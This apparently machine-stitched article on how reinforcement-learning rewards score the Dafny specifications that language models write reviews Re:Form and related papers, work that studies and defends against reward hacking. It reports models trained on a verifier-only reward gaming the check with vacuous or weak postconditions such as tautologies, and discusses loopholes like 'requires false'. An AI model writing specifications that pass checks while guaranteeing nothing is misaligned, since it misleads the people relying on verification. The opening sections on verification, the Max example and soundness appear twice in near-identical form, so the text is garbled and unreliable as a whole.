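# Scoring the specifications that language models write for their own verified programs

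## What a verifier checks and what it leaves open

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The specification is a written description of what the program must do. Its preconditions state what the program may assume about its inputs, and its postconditions state what the program guarantees about its outputs. A tool called a verifier takes the program and its specification and attempts the proof. Engineers have made the effort to verify operating system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries because a proof covers all of these inputs, while a test suite checks only the ones somebody thought of.

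*Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 entry-level programs. Researchers have therefore turned to large language models to write the code, the proofs and increasingly the specifications too. The verifier then also serves as a training signal, which is attractive because it requires no human labour and does not accept a false proof.

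A verifier checks only whether a program meets its specification, not whether the specification is worth meeting. If a model writes its own specification and is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts the program, it can get the reward by writing a specification that requires very little.

Human engineers have left such gaps too. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system. IronFleet's code executed each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues, who were studying faults in verified systems, wrote a small patch that turned off the removal of duplicate requests, and the broken system still passed verification.

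### Specifications, proof annotations and verifiers

Research in this area often uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The Dafny method below returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or -1 if the array is empty. It is lightly adapted from the running example in *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
{
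  if a.Length == 0 { return -1; }
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Max has no specification yet. An author adds one by writing `requires` clauses (preconditions) and `ensures` clauses (postconditions) between the first line and the body. Proof annotations, such as loop invariants, assertions and lemmas, are separate from the specification and supply intermediate facts to the verifier. *AxDafny* (2026) likewise separates `requires` and `ensures` from `invariant` and `assert`. Deleting a proof annotation leaves the method's specification unchanged, but it may well affect whether the verifier can find the proof.

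*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes how Dafny verifies a method. Dafny starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the body to compute the weakest condition that guarantees the body terminates with the postcondition true. It then negates the statement "the precondition implies this weakest condition" and passes the result to an SMT solver, which automatically searches for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver proves that no such values exist, then no permitted input breaks the specification and the method verifies.

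Loops complicate this, because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. The author has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) sets out, Dafny must then prove that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once the loop condition has become false. A useful invariant for Max is that `m` is at least as large as every element before position `i`. At the start this is true because `m` is `a[0]` and `i` is 1. A pass preserves it because the body raises `m` whenever `a[i]` is larger. When the loop stops, `i` equals the length of the array, and "every element before `i`" has become "every element". (The last step needs a second invariant, that `i` stays between 1 and the length.)

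If the invariant is missing, Dafny reports an error even though the program is correct and the postcondition is true. Lahiri (2024) says in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that verifiers of this kind are sound but not necessarily complete, so people normally treat a failed proof as "unknown". In training, however, a failed proof usually receives a reward of zero.

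Verus brings the same approach to Rust. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) explain in *A benchmark for vericoding* that Dafny and Verus programs mix code with proof hints and leave a solver to finish the proof, whereas a Lean author states a theorem about the function and proves it with tactics, which are commands that each advance the proof. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *VERINA* that this helps language models, because a model can use the visible steps to find where a proof went wrong, while a solver is a black box. Explicit proofs also seem to be harder to produce. Off-the-shelf models tested by Bursuc and colleagues succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the task sets were not identical. The choice of language matters little to what a specification is worth, because Lean also accepts empty specifications, such as a theorem whose conclusion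 is simply `True`, which has a one-word proof.

### Four specifications for Max

Here are four specifications that a model might write for Max. The last three follow Huang and colleagues.

| Candidate | Clauses | A wrong result it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | `ensures true` | 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] |
| Weak | `requires a.Length > 0`<br>`ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]` | 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] |
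| Strong | `ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]`<br>`ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]` | 99 for the empty array |
| Complete | both clauses of the strong candidate, and<br>`ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1` | none |

The vacuous candidate verifies because it leaves nothing to prove about the result. Dafny still checks that the array accesses stay in range and that the loop ends, but the invariant on `i` is enough to prove both. The weak candidate verifies with the two invariants already given.

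The strong candidate needs one more invariant, that `m` is always an element of the array. This is true at the start, when `m` is `a[0]`, and it stays true because the loop only assigns array elements to `m`. On the empty array, both postconditions hold automatically because the condition of the first is false and the second ranges over no positions. So the early return of -1 satisfies them, as would any other number.

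The complete candidate needs no other invariants because the program handles the empty array before the loop begins. But if the model writes the right postconditions and omits the membership invariant, verification fails. Dafny can prove that `m` is at least as large as every element when the loop ends, but not that `m` is one of them. This mistake is easy to make because each clause added to a specification must be proved and may need another annotation.

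The verifier accepts the vacuous, weak and strong candidates but rejects the only one that specifies exactly what Max does.

### Soundness and completeness

The difference between the four is easiest to state with sets. Call a pair of an input x and an output y a behaviour. Let P be the set of behaviours that the program can produce, and S the set that the specification allows. A specification allows (x, y) when Pre(x) implies Post(x, y), where Pre and Post stand for all its preconditions and all its postconditions. If x violates the precondition, the implication is true whatever y is, and the specification allows every output for that input. For deterministic methods, which always give the same output for the same input, Huang and colleagues define two properties:

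- Soundness: P ⊆ S. Every behaviour of the program is one the specification allows.
- Completeness: S ⊆ P. Every behaviour the specification allows is one the program can produce.

When P ⊆ S and S ⊆ P both hold, S = P and the specification describes the program exactly. A successful verification establishes only P ⊆ S, so it doesn't show how much of S lies outside P.

All four candidates for Max are sound, including the one that Dafny rejected. Soundness is a relation between two sets, so it can hold even when Dafny fails to prove it. The candidates differ in completeness. S contains every pair of an array and an integer for the vacuous candidate, ([3, 1, 4, 1, 5], 100) for the weak one, and ([], 99) for the strong one. For the complete candidate, S equals P.

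A specification can be incomplete because its postcondition is too weak or its precondition is too strong. The weak candidate's postcondition, for example, permits any sufficiently large number. The precondition `requires a.Length > 0` excludes the empty array, even though Max has well-defined behaviour on it. I expect readers to overlook an overly strong precondition more often, because an extra `requires` clause looks like extra rigour.

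## What a verifier checks and what it leaves open

Formal verification means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, a written description of what the program must do, on every input the specification covers. The specification's preconditions state what the program may assume about its inputs, and its postconditions state what the program guarantees about its outputs. A tool called a verifier takes the program and the specification and tries to prove that the program meets the specification. Unlike a proof, a test suite checks only the inputs somebody thought of, which is why engineers have made the effort to verify operating system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries.

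*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 entry-level programs. Researchers have therefore turned to large language models to write the code, the proofs and, increasingly, the specifications. The verifier then also provides a training signal, which is attractive because the verifier needs no human judge and does not accept a false proof.

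A verifier checks only whether a program meets its specification, not whether the specification was worth meeting. A model that writes its own specification and earns reward whenever the verifier accepts can earn it with a specification that rules out very little.

Human engineers have left such gaps as well. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to execute each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues, who were studying faults in verified systems, wrote a small patch that switched off the removal of duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification.

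### Specifications, proof annotations and verifiers

Researchers in this area often use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The method below returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or -1 if the array is empty. It is lightly adapted from the running example in *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
{
  if a.Length == 0 { return -1; }
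  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Max has no specification yet. An author adds one by writing `requires` clauses (preconditions) and `ensures` clauses (postconditions) between the first line and the body. Proof annotations, which are separate from the specification, are loop invariants, assertions and lemmas that give the verifier intermediate facts. *AxDafny* (2026) also separates `requires` and `ensures` from `invariant` and `assert`. Deleting a proof annotation doesn't change what the method guarantees, but it may well affect whether the verifier can find the proof.

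*MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes how Dafny verifies a method. Dafny works backwards from the postcondition through the body to compute the weakest condition under which the body must terminate with the postcondition true. It then negates the statement "the precondition implies this weakest condition" and passes the result to an SMT solver, an automatic tool that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver shows that no such values exist, then no permitted input breaks the specification, and the method verifies.

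Loops complicate this, because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. The author has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) sets out, Dafny must then prove that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition once the loop condition has become false. A useful invariant for Max is that `m` is at least as large as every element before position `i`. At the start this is true because `m` is `a[0]` and `i` is 1. A pass preserves it because the body raises `m` whenever `a[i]` is larger. When the loop stops, `i` equals the length of the array, and "every element before `i`" has become "every element". (The last step needs a second invariant, that `i` stays between 1 and the length.)

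If the author leaves the invariant out, Dafny reports an error even though the program is correct and the postcondition is true. Lahiri (2024) notes in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that such verifiers are sound but not necessarily complete. People therefore normally read a failed proof as "unknown", but it counts as a failure under a reward that depends on passing the verifier.

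Verus brings the same approach to the Rust language. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) explain in *A benchmark for vericoding* that Dafny and Verus interleave code with proof hints and a solver finishes the proof, whereas a Lean author states a theorem about the function and proves it with tactics, commands that each advance the proof. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *VERINA* that Lean's approach helps language models because the visible steps let a model find where a proof went wrong, while a solver is a black box. Explicit proofs also seem harder to produce. In tests by Bursuc and colleagues, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the three languages did not have identical task sets. In all three languages, a proof guarantees only what the specification states, so a Lean theorem whose conclusion is simply `True` can be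 proved in one word without showing anything about the function.

### Four specifications for Max

Here are four specifications that a model might write for Max. The weak, strong and complete ones follow Huang and colleagues.

| Candidate | Clauses | A wrong result it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | `ensures true` | 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] |
| Weak | `requires a.Length > 0`; `ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]` | 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] |
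| Strong | `ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]`; `ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]` | 99 for the empty array |
| Complete | both clauses of the strong candidate, and `ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1` | none |

The vacuous candidate verifies because it leaves nothing to prove about the result. Dafny still checks that the array accesses stay in range and that the loop ends, but the invariant on `i` is enough to prove both. The weak candidate verifies with the two invariants already given.

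The strong candidate needs one more invariant, that `m` is always an element of the array. This is true at the start, when `m` is `a[0]`, and it stays true because the loop only assigns array elements to `m`. On the empty array, both postconditions hold automatically because the condition of the first is false and the second ranges over no positions. The early return of -1 therefore satisfies them, as would any other number.

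The complete candidate needs only those invariants, since the program handles the empty array before the loop begins. If the model writes the right postconditions but forgets the invariant about membership, verification fails. The remaining invariants establish that `m` is at least as large as every element when the loop ends, but not that `m` is one of the elements. This mistake is easy to make because each additional clause in a specification must be proved and may need another annotation.

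The verifier accepts the vacuous, weak and strong candidates and rejects the only one that fully specifies what Max does.

### Soundness and completeness

Sets make the difference between the four precise. Call a pair of an input x and an output y a behaviour. Let P be the set of behaviours that the program can produce, and S the set that the specification allows. A specification allows (x, y) when Pre(x) implies Post(x, y), where Pre and Post stand for all its preconditions and all its postconditions. If x violates the precondition, the implication is true whatever y is, and the specification allows every output for that input. For deterministic methods, which always give the same output for the same input, Huang and colleagues define two properties:

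- Soundness: P ⊆ S. The specification allows every behaviour of the program.
- Completeness: S ⊆ P. The program can produce every behaviour that the specification allows.

A successful verification establishes only that P ⊆ S, where P is the set of behaviors the program can produce and S is the set the specification allows. It doesn't show how much of S lies outside P. If S ⊆ P also holds, then S = P and the specification describes the program exactly.

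All four candidates for Max are sound, including the one that Dafny rejected. Soundness is a relation between two sets, and it can hold even when a proof attempt fails. The candidates differ in completeness. For the vacuous candidate, S contains every possible pair of an array and an integer. For the weak candidate, S still contains ([3, 1, 4, 1, 5], 100), and for the strong candidate, it still contains ([], 99). For the complete candidate, S equals P.

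A specification can be incomplete because its postcondition is too weak, as when the weak candidate permits any sufficiently large number, or because its precondition is too strong. The clause `requires a.Length > 0` excludes the empty array, on which Max has well-defined behaviour, so the specification doesn't constrain the result there. An overly strong precondition is easy to overlook because an extra `requires` clause looks like extra rigour. The extreme case is `requires false`, which no input satisfies. Such a specification is vacuous in the same sense as `ensures true`, because it rules out no behaviour. The clause `ensures m == m` is also vacuous, but a filter that searched for the word "true" would miss it.

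Incomplete specifications also cause problems for a method's callers, because Dafny verifies a caller against the specification of the method it calls and ignores the body. For example, a caller that gets a value from Max and then looks up its position in the array cannot be proved correct from the weak candidate, which allows Max to return a value that is not in the array. The caller must also prove that the array is non-empty before it may call Max.

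Existing datasets often contain such gaps. Silva and colleagues class a specification as weak if it permits two different outputs for the same allowed input, and they found 3,323 weak specifications among 3,910 verified Dafny methods. This proportion doesn't show how often weak specifications arise naturally, because one of their two source datasets, VeriEquivBench, deliberately includes a weak specification for each problem. But even among the specifications labelled strong in VeriEquivBench's single-method files, 70.2% were weak. Language models assigned those labels, but people also mistake weak specifications for strong ones. Lahiri examined a specification that human reviewers had marked as strong, for a method that finds the elements shared by two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no repeats, so an empty result would satisfy it even when the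 arrays share elements.

Terminology differs between papers. Ye and colleagues compare the set of programs that a generated specification accepts with the set that a reference specification accepts. They call the generated specification sound if it accepts only correct programs, and complete if it accepts all correct programs. By their definitions `ensures true` is complete and unsound, while by those of Huang and colleagues it is sound and incomplete. Silva and colleagues reserve "vacuous" for specifications that no input satisfies, so they count `ensures true` as weak. They call a specification "strong" if it permits exactly one output for each permitted input. A specification that fixed the maximum of every non-empty array but excluded the empty array would therefore be strong, even though its precondition is overly strong. When results from two papers seem to conflict, it helps to check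 which set of programs contains the other in each result.

### The program and the intent behind it

Both inclusions compare a specification with a given program, which may itself be wrong. Scores based on them are program-relative, whereas an intent-relative score compares the specification with what the task asked for. Suppose the person who asked for Max wanted 0 for an empty array. The complete candidate still describes the code exactly, so a program-relative score gives it full marks despite the bug. The same problem arises when a request is ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Code that keeps one copy of each number turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], but a user who wanted every repeated number gone expected [1, 3, 4]. Each reading has its own exact specification, and the user's intended reading can't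 be determined from the code. Lahiri concludes that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. An automatic intent-relative score therefore has to rely on a stand-in for the user's judgment, such as tests or a reference specification, and any errors in the stand-in carry over to the score.

### What a verifier-only reward teaches

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example outputs. Reinforcement learning instead has the model sample its own outputs, called rollouts, gives each one a numerical reward, and adjusts the model so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. Yan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which samples several rollouts for the same task and scores each against the others. If a group of G rollouts earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

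$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Each update favors rollouts according to their advantage, making those with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The full training objective also clips the change so that a single update cannot move an output's probability too far, and it can include a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

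If the four candidates for Max form one group, and the reward is 1 when the verifier accepts and 0 when it does not, the mean reward is 0.75. The population standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433.

| Candidate | Verifier | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | accepts | 1 | +0.58 |
| Weak | accepts | 1 | +0.58 |
| Strong | accepts | 1 | +0.58 |
| Complete, one invariant missing | fails | 0 | -1.73 |

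The vacuous candidate gets the same positive advantage as the strong one, and the complete candidate gets a negative advantage three times as large in magnitude. Since the whole rollout shares one advantage, the update makes the correct clause about the empty array less likely, along with the omission that caused the failure.

If the model had remembered the invariant, all four rewards would be 1, every numerator in the formula would be zero, and the group would still give the model no reason to prefer the complete specification to `ensures true`. Over many groups, the average reward for a given kind of specification is the share of attempts that verify. That share is close to 1 for a vacuous specification. For a complete one, it depends on how reliably the model writes the annotations, and at best it equals the vacuous specification's share. Huang and colleagues call the result a local optimum,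 and Yan and colleagues saw specifications grow weaker during training under a verifier-only reward. To separate candidates that all verify, a reward needs some information about the part of S that lies outside P, either from wrong outputs that the specification should reject or from a second specification to compare it with.

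## Re:Form: rewarding specifications that imply a reference

A second specification can supply the missing information. Yan and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a reference specification for each training program, and rewarded smaller models for specifications that logically imply the reference. They also trained the same models on the verifier's verdict alone, so Re:Form allows a direct comparison of the two rewards.

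### Task, data and models

The model receives a Dafny program without its specification and proof annotations, and must return the whole program with both filled in. It copies the code and doesn't write any. Asking for the missing clauses alone would be more efficient, but in a pilot study existing models struggled to state where each clause belonged. The models also answer directly, with no reasoning in natural language beforehand. (The fine-tuning prompt in the appendix tells the model to keep the preconditions and postconditions it is given. That fits neither the task as Yan and colleagues define it nor the outputs they print, in which the model writes both.)

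Only about 1,200 public Dafny programs remained after cleaning, so most of the data consists of Python programs that Claude translated into Dafny. Yan and colleagues chose Claude because it converted 55 of 100 trial programs, more than any of the seven other models they tried. Claude first wrote the Dafny code without a specification, then added one to the main function, then one to each helper function. At each step it had up to ten rounds of repair using the verifier's error messages. The pipeline discarded any program whose final version did not verify, and people only spot-checked the results.

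Yan and colleagues give the total as 20,000 programs, but their breakdown by source adds up to about 17,500. The project released a dataset of that size through Veri-Code, its account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They deliberately used only 3,000 programs for SFT, to teach Dafny's syntax and basic semantics. They used another 4,500 for reinforcement learning and held out 512 for testing. The models come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

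The held-out programs come from the same pipeline as the training data and mostly contain one or two functions. Yan and colleagues built DafnyComp as a harder test. They took functions with one input and one output from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, kept those with fairly complex control flow, and had Claude assemble them into programs in which the functions call one another. Claude then translated these programs into Dafny and wrote specifications for them. The test set consists of 300 verified programs. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark separately, with programs of two to five functions. One weak specification can make the functions that depend on it unprovable. According to the paper's project page, syntactic correctness was 99% and verification was 7% in tests of 13 models.

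### Training on the verifier's verdict alone

The verifier-only run rewarded a rollout for compiling and for verifying. At 3 billion parameters, the share of held-out programs that verified rose from 48.0% after SFT to 85.2%. Yan and colleagues measured the quality of the specifications by the spec superiority rate, the share of programs whose generated specification is at least as strong as the reference. This rate kept falling during the run because the model had learned to leave out clauses it could not prove and to write clauses that needed hardly any proof.

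The appendix prints some of these for a method that converts an arithmetic expression into reverse Polish notation, where operators follow their operands. Two of its postconditions are:

```
ensures |rpn| >= 0
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |rpn| ==> rpn[i].Number? || true
```

Both clauses are always true, because no sequence has a negative length and anything joined to `true` by "or" is true. The method could return an empty list for every expression and still satisfy them. Another example in the appendix specifies that `"abc" == "abc"`.

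Other specifications kept some content but omitted the part that mattered. One method searches for the letter p in a square grid with n rows. Its reference specification requires the grid to contain a p and guarantees that the returned position is inside the grid and contains a p. The verifier-only model's specification guaranteed only that each coordinate lies between -1 and n - 1, which a method could satisfy without reading the grid.

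Despite this decline, the superiority rate that Yan and colleagues tabulate for the verifier-only run is slightly above the SFT rate at every model size (30.7% against 26.6% at 3 billion parameters). Presumably the rate climbed early in training, as more programs verified, and the tabulated figure dates from before the worst of the decline. Among the programs that verified, the quality of the specifications clearly dropped. If every program counted as superior also verified, 55% of the 3B model's verified programs matched or beat the reference after SFT, and only 36% did after verifier-only training.

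### The two implications of the subset reward

Yan and colleagues then added a third component, the subset reward. It is granted when Dafny can prove two implications, where "ref" marks the reference and "gen" the generated specification:

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{ref} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}_{gen}$$

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{ref} \Rightarrow (\mathrm{Post}_{gen} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}_{ref})$$

The generated specification must cover every input that the reference covers and, on those inputs, guarantee at least as much as the reference does.

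Re:Form gives an example in which the code starts from k, subtracts 1 in a loop that runs n times, and returns the result. The reference requires n > 0 and k > n and ensures a result of at least 0. The generated specification requires only n ≥ 0 and k ≥ 0, and ensures that the result is exactly k - n. Every input that meets the reference precondition also meets the generated one, so the first implication holds. For those inputs k is larger than n, so k - n is at least 0 and the second implication holds too. The second implication has to include the reference precondition because the generated specification also covers inputs that the reference excludes, such as n = 5 and k = 2, where the correct result of -3 violates the reference postcondition.

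Whether a candidate for Max earns the subset reward depends on the reference. The table shows which of the four candidates would earn it if Claude had written the weak, the strong or the complete specification as the reference, assuming that each candidate has the proof annotations it needs to verify.

| Candidate | Reference is weak | Reference is strong | Reference is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
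| Vacuous | no | no | no |
| Weak | yes | no | no |
| Strong | yes | yes | no |
| Complete | yes | yes | yes |

If the strong specification is the reference, its precondition is true because it has no `requires` clause. The vacuous candidate passes the first implication but fails the second, because a result of 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] satisfies `ensures true` and violates the reference. The weak candidate fails the first because it excludes the empty array, and the second because it allows a result of 100. The complete candidate passes both. It would fail an equivalence check because it is better than the reference, which is a good reason to check only one direction.

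A model might try to get around the check by writing `requires false`, which makes the verifier accept any postcondition. The second implication doesn't catch this if the model also copies in a strong postcondition. But the first implication becomes "true implies false", which Dafny rejects. Dafny also rejects the first implication for any other reference that covers at least one input.

The opposite case is an impossible postcondition, `ensures false`, which passes both implications because a false statement implies everything. The verifier has to reject it, and does, because Max returns a value on every array and no value makes `false` true. The subset reward is therefore safe only in combination with verification. Yan and colleagues also trained a variant without the verification reward, in which `ensures false` might have become the easiest way to score. Its verification rate stayed above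 the SFT rate, so the model evidently did not adopt `ensures false`, perhaps because the subset check ran only on programs that had verified.

In terms of sets, let S_gen and S_ref be the behaviours that the two specifications allow, and take any behaviour (x, y) in S_gen. If x violates the reference precondition, S_ref allows the behaviour automatically. If x satisfies it, then x also satisfies the generated precondition, by the first implication, so y must satisfy the generated postcondition and, by the second, the reference postcondition. Either way (x, y) is in S_ref. Verification adds that P, the set of behaviours the program can produce, lies inside S_gen, so a fully rewarded specification satisfies

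$$P \subseteq S_{gen} \subseteq S_{ref}$$

The reward thus uses the reference to limit how loose a specification can be. It is also a program-relative score, because Claude wrote the references for the code and kept only those that the code met. A bug in the code would therefore pass into the reference.

One of the printed successes doesn't fit this account. For the grid method, the model trained with the subset reward wrote two conditional promises. If both coordinates are -1, the grid contains no p, and if neither is -1, they point to a p. Yan and colleagues call this strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed it places no condition on results where exactly one coordinate is -1, such as (-1, 0). The reference forbids that result on any grid that contains a p, so the model's promises don't imply the reference.

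The way the check runs may explain this. Yan and colleagues insert the two implications into the method's code as assertions and run Dafny on the result. If the assertions come after the code has computed its result, Dafny can use facts about that computation as well as the generated postcondition. For a short method without loops, it might then prove the reference postcondition from the code alone, and even `ensures true` would earn credit. The check did reject `ensures true` in three of the failures they examined later, so this flaw, if it exists, does not always let `ensures true` pass.

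### Results

The table gives the verification rate and then the spec superiority rate, in percent, on the 512 held-out programs with one attempt per program. The last column gives results for training with two added regularizers, a KL penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model and an entropy bonus for keeping the outputs varied.

| Parameters | SFT | Verifier-only reward | Subset reward added | Subset reward with regularizers |
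|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 | 60.9 / 28.5 |
| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 | 59.0 / 31.8 |
| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 | 73.4 / 42.0 |
| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 | 74.0 / 44.1 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 | 84.0 / 53.9 |

At 14 billion parameters, the subset reward raised the superiority rate by 18 points over the verifier-only run and lowered the verification rate by 6.7 points. Yan and colleagues describe this loss as slight, which is fair for the largest model, but the smallest lost 27 points. Apparently, a small model can write specifications that verify and can attempt stronger ones, but it often cannot supply the annotations that the stronger ones need.

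The regularizers lowered the single-attempt rates at every model size. Yan and colleagues kept them for their main results because the entropy bonus helps when the model gets many attempts. With 128 rollouts per program, more programs received at least one superior specification. But the bonus also destabilized training, which tended to collapse after about 100 steps.

On DafnyComp, the 14B model verified 14.0% of programs after reinforcement learning, compared with 8.3% after SFT and 2.7% for Claude. The superiority rate rose from 4.7% to 7.7%, or from 14 to 23 of the 300 programs, which Yan and colleagues report as a relative gain of 63.8%. If the two results were independent samples, the gap would be about one and a half standard errors, so it is weak evidence that stronger specifications carry over to programs with several functions. The gain in verification, from 25 programs to 42, is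 more convincing.

### How novelty was judged

A model rewarded for matching references might only reproduce patterns it saw during SFT. To test this, Yan and colleagues drew 128 rollouts per program from the SFT model and joined all their postconditions into one condition. They then used Dafny to check whether adding the reinforcement-learned model's postcondition narrowed that condition. If Dafny could not prove the two versions equivalent, they counted the postcondition as novel. Rephrased clauses and tautologies don't count under this test. They also added the generated precondition to both sides so that a model could not score by repeating its precondition as a postcondition.

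For about 8% of programs, at least one of 128 rollouts from the trained 3B model contained a novel postcondition. For the variant trained without the verification reward, the figure exceeded 17%. In one printed example, the method scales a list of numbers, and the new postcondition gives the exact value of each output element, including which of two factors the method applies. No rollout from the SFT model specified this.

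This is good evidence that the model did more than copy. The percentages are less certain, because the test counts a failed proof as a sign of novelty, so the model gets credit for a rephrased clause when Dafny fails to prove it equivalent. The equivalence test also doesn't establish that the new postcondition is true of the program, which is a particular concern for the variant that had no reward for verifying. Some of the appendix's other examples are less impressive because they include loop-level `modifies` and `decreases` clauses. These are proof annotations that tell Dafny what a loop may change and why it ends, and they don't change the method's specification.

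### What the reference limits

The reference specifications were selected in much the same way as the outputs of the verifier-only run. Claude revised each one until it verified, and deleting a clause can remove a verification error. The pipeline did not then measure how strong the final specification was. Silva and colleagues' count of weak specifications in existing Dafny datasets suggests that this omission matters.

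The model can also lose its reward because the reference is strange. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of the 3B model and show one that involves weather data. The reference requires every recorded value to be at least -273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius but a peculiar limit for humidity and air pressure. The model's precondition requires humidity and pressure to be at least 0 and places no limit on temperature. A humidity of -5 satisfies the reference precondition but not the model's, so the first implication fails. The reverse implication fails too, because the model's precondition allows temperatures below -273.15. Yan and colleagues classify the case as a weak specification, but the two specifications look incomparable, and the model's is arguably more sensible.

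Re:Form classifies 60 of the 115 failures as weak, 51 as specifications Dafny could not verify, and only 4 as trivial. The small number of trivial ones supports the paper's view that the subset reward fixed the verifier-only model's worst problem, which was writing trivial specifications. But the paper also lists parse failures in the subset check among the common patterns in the weak category, so some of those 60 specifications may have been good.

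The subset reward gives no partial credit for implying only part of the reference. Suppose the reference for Max is the complete specification and a group contains the vacuous, weak and strong candidates. All three verify and none implies the reference, so they receive the same reward, and training does not favor the strong candidate over `ensures true`. Within such a group, the subset reward has the same effect as the verifier-only reward. Such groups were probably common. Training used four rollouts per program, and the 3B model started with a superiority rate of 26.6%. If every program had been equally hard, about 29% of groups would have contained no success, and the real share was probably higher because programs differ in difficulty.

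Proof failures make this worse. To reward a specification, Dafny must prove the program and both implications, and the model loses credit if any of these proofs times out, just as it would for a real defect. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Dafny's solver sometimes fails to confirm a valid specification, but say it never accepts an invalid one. That keeps the model from being rewarded for false claims about the program, but clauses that are hard to prove still earn less on average than equally true clauses that are easy to prove.

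Once a specification implies the reference, improving it further earns no additional reward. Huang and colleagues, who reward specifications for rejecting wrong outputs, re-ran Re:Form's reward for comparison and saw this happen with a search method called findItem. An additional clause can lower the expected reward, because the verifier may fail to prove it. In the table for Max, the weak, strong and complete candidates all earn full credit when the reference is weak, and the weak one is the easiest to prove.

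Yan and colleagues list the dependence on a reference as a limitation and give two reasons for accepting it. The first is that the model does not imitate the reference and sometimes surpasses it. The grid method was meant to illustrate the model surpassing its reference, but the scaling method does so more clearly. Surpassing the reference earns no extra reward, but a model that learns to write exact postconditions on programs with strong references may keep doing so where the reference is weak. The second reason is that human-written references would have cost too much for a dataset of this size, so they used machine-written ones.

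The other reason is that specifications can be ordered by strength, so the references can be improved during training. If the model writes a specification and proves it stronger than Claude's, that specification could become the reference for the next round. The chain of inclusions above supports this idea, because each replacement would bring S_ref closer to P without excluding anything the program does. Yan and colleagues did not try this and kept Claude's references fixed in the runs they report. It would also depend on the model writing specifications stronger than the reference when it gets no extra reward for doing so.

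## Equivalence checks: Clover, CLEVER, Verina and independent formalizations

Re:Form's subset reward checks one implication, from the generated specification to the reference. An equivalence check also requires the reverse, so that the two specifications mean the same thing:

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{gen} \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{Pre}_{ref}$$

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{ref} \Rightarrow (\mathrm{Post}_{gen} \Leftrightarrow \mathrm{Post}_{ref})$$

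*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses Dafny to prove the two lines as separate lemmas. If both hold, the two specifications allow the same behaviours, but specifications that allow the same behaviours can still fail the check. For example, deleting the clause `requires a.Length > 0` from the weak candidate for Max doesn't change which behaviours it allows, because its postcondition holds for any result on the empty array. The preconditions now differ, though, so the first lemma fails. That verdict seems right to me, since only one version makes callers prove that the array is non-empty.

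### What the reverse implication adds

Re:Form relied on the verifier to reject the impossible postcondition `ensures false`. An equivalence check can score a specification before anyone has written the program. It rejects `ensures false` through the reverse implication, from the reference to the generated postcondition, which fails provided that some result can satisfy the reference.

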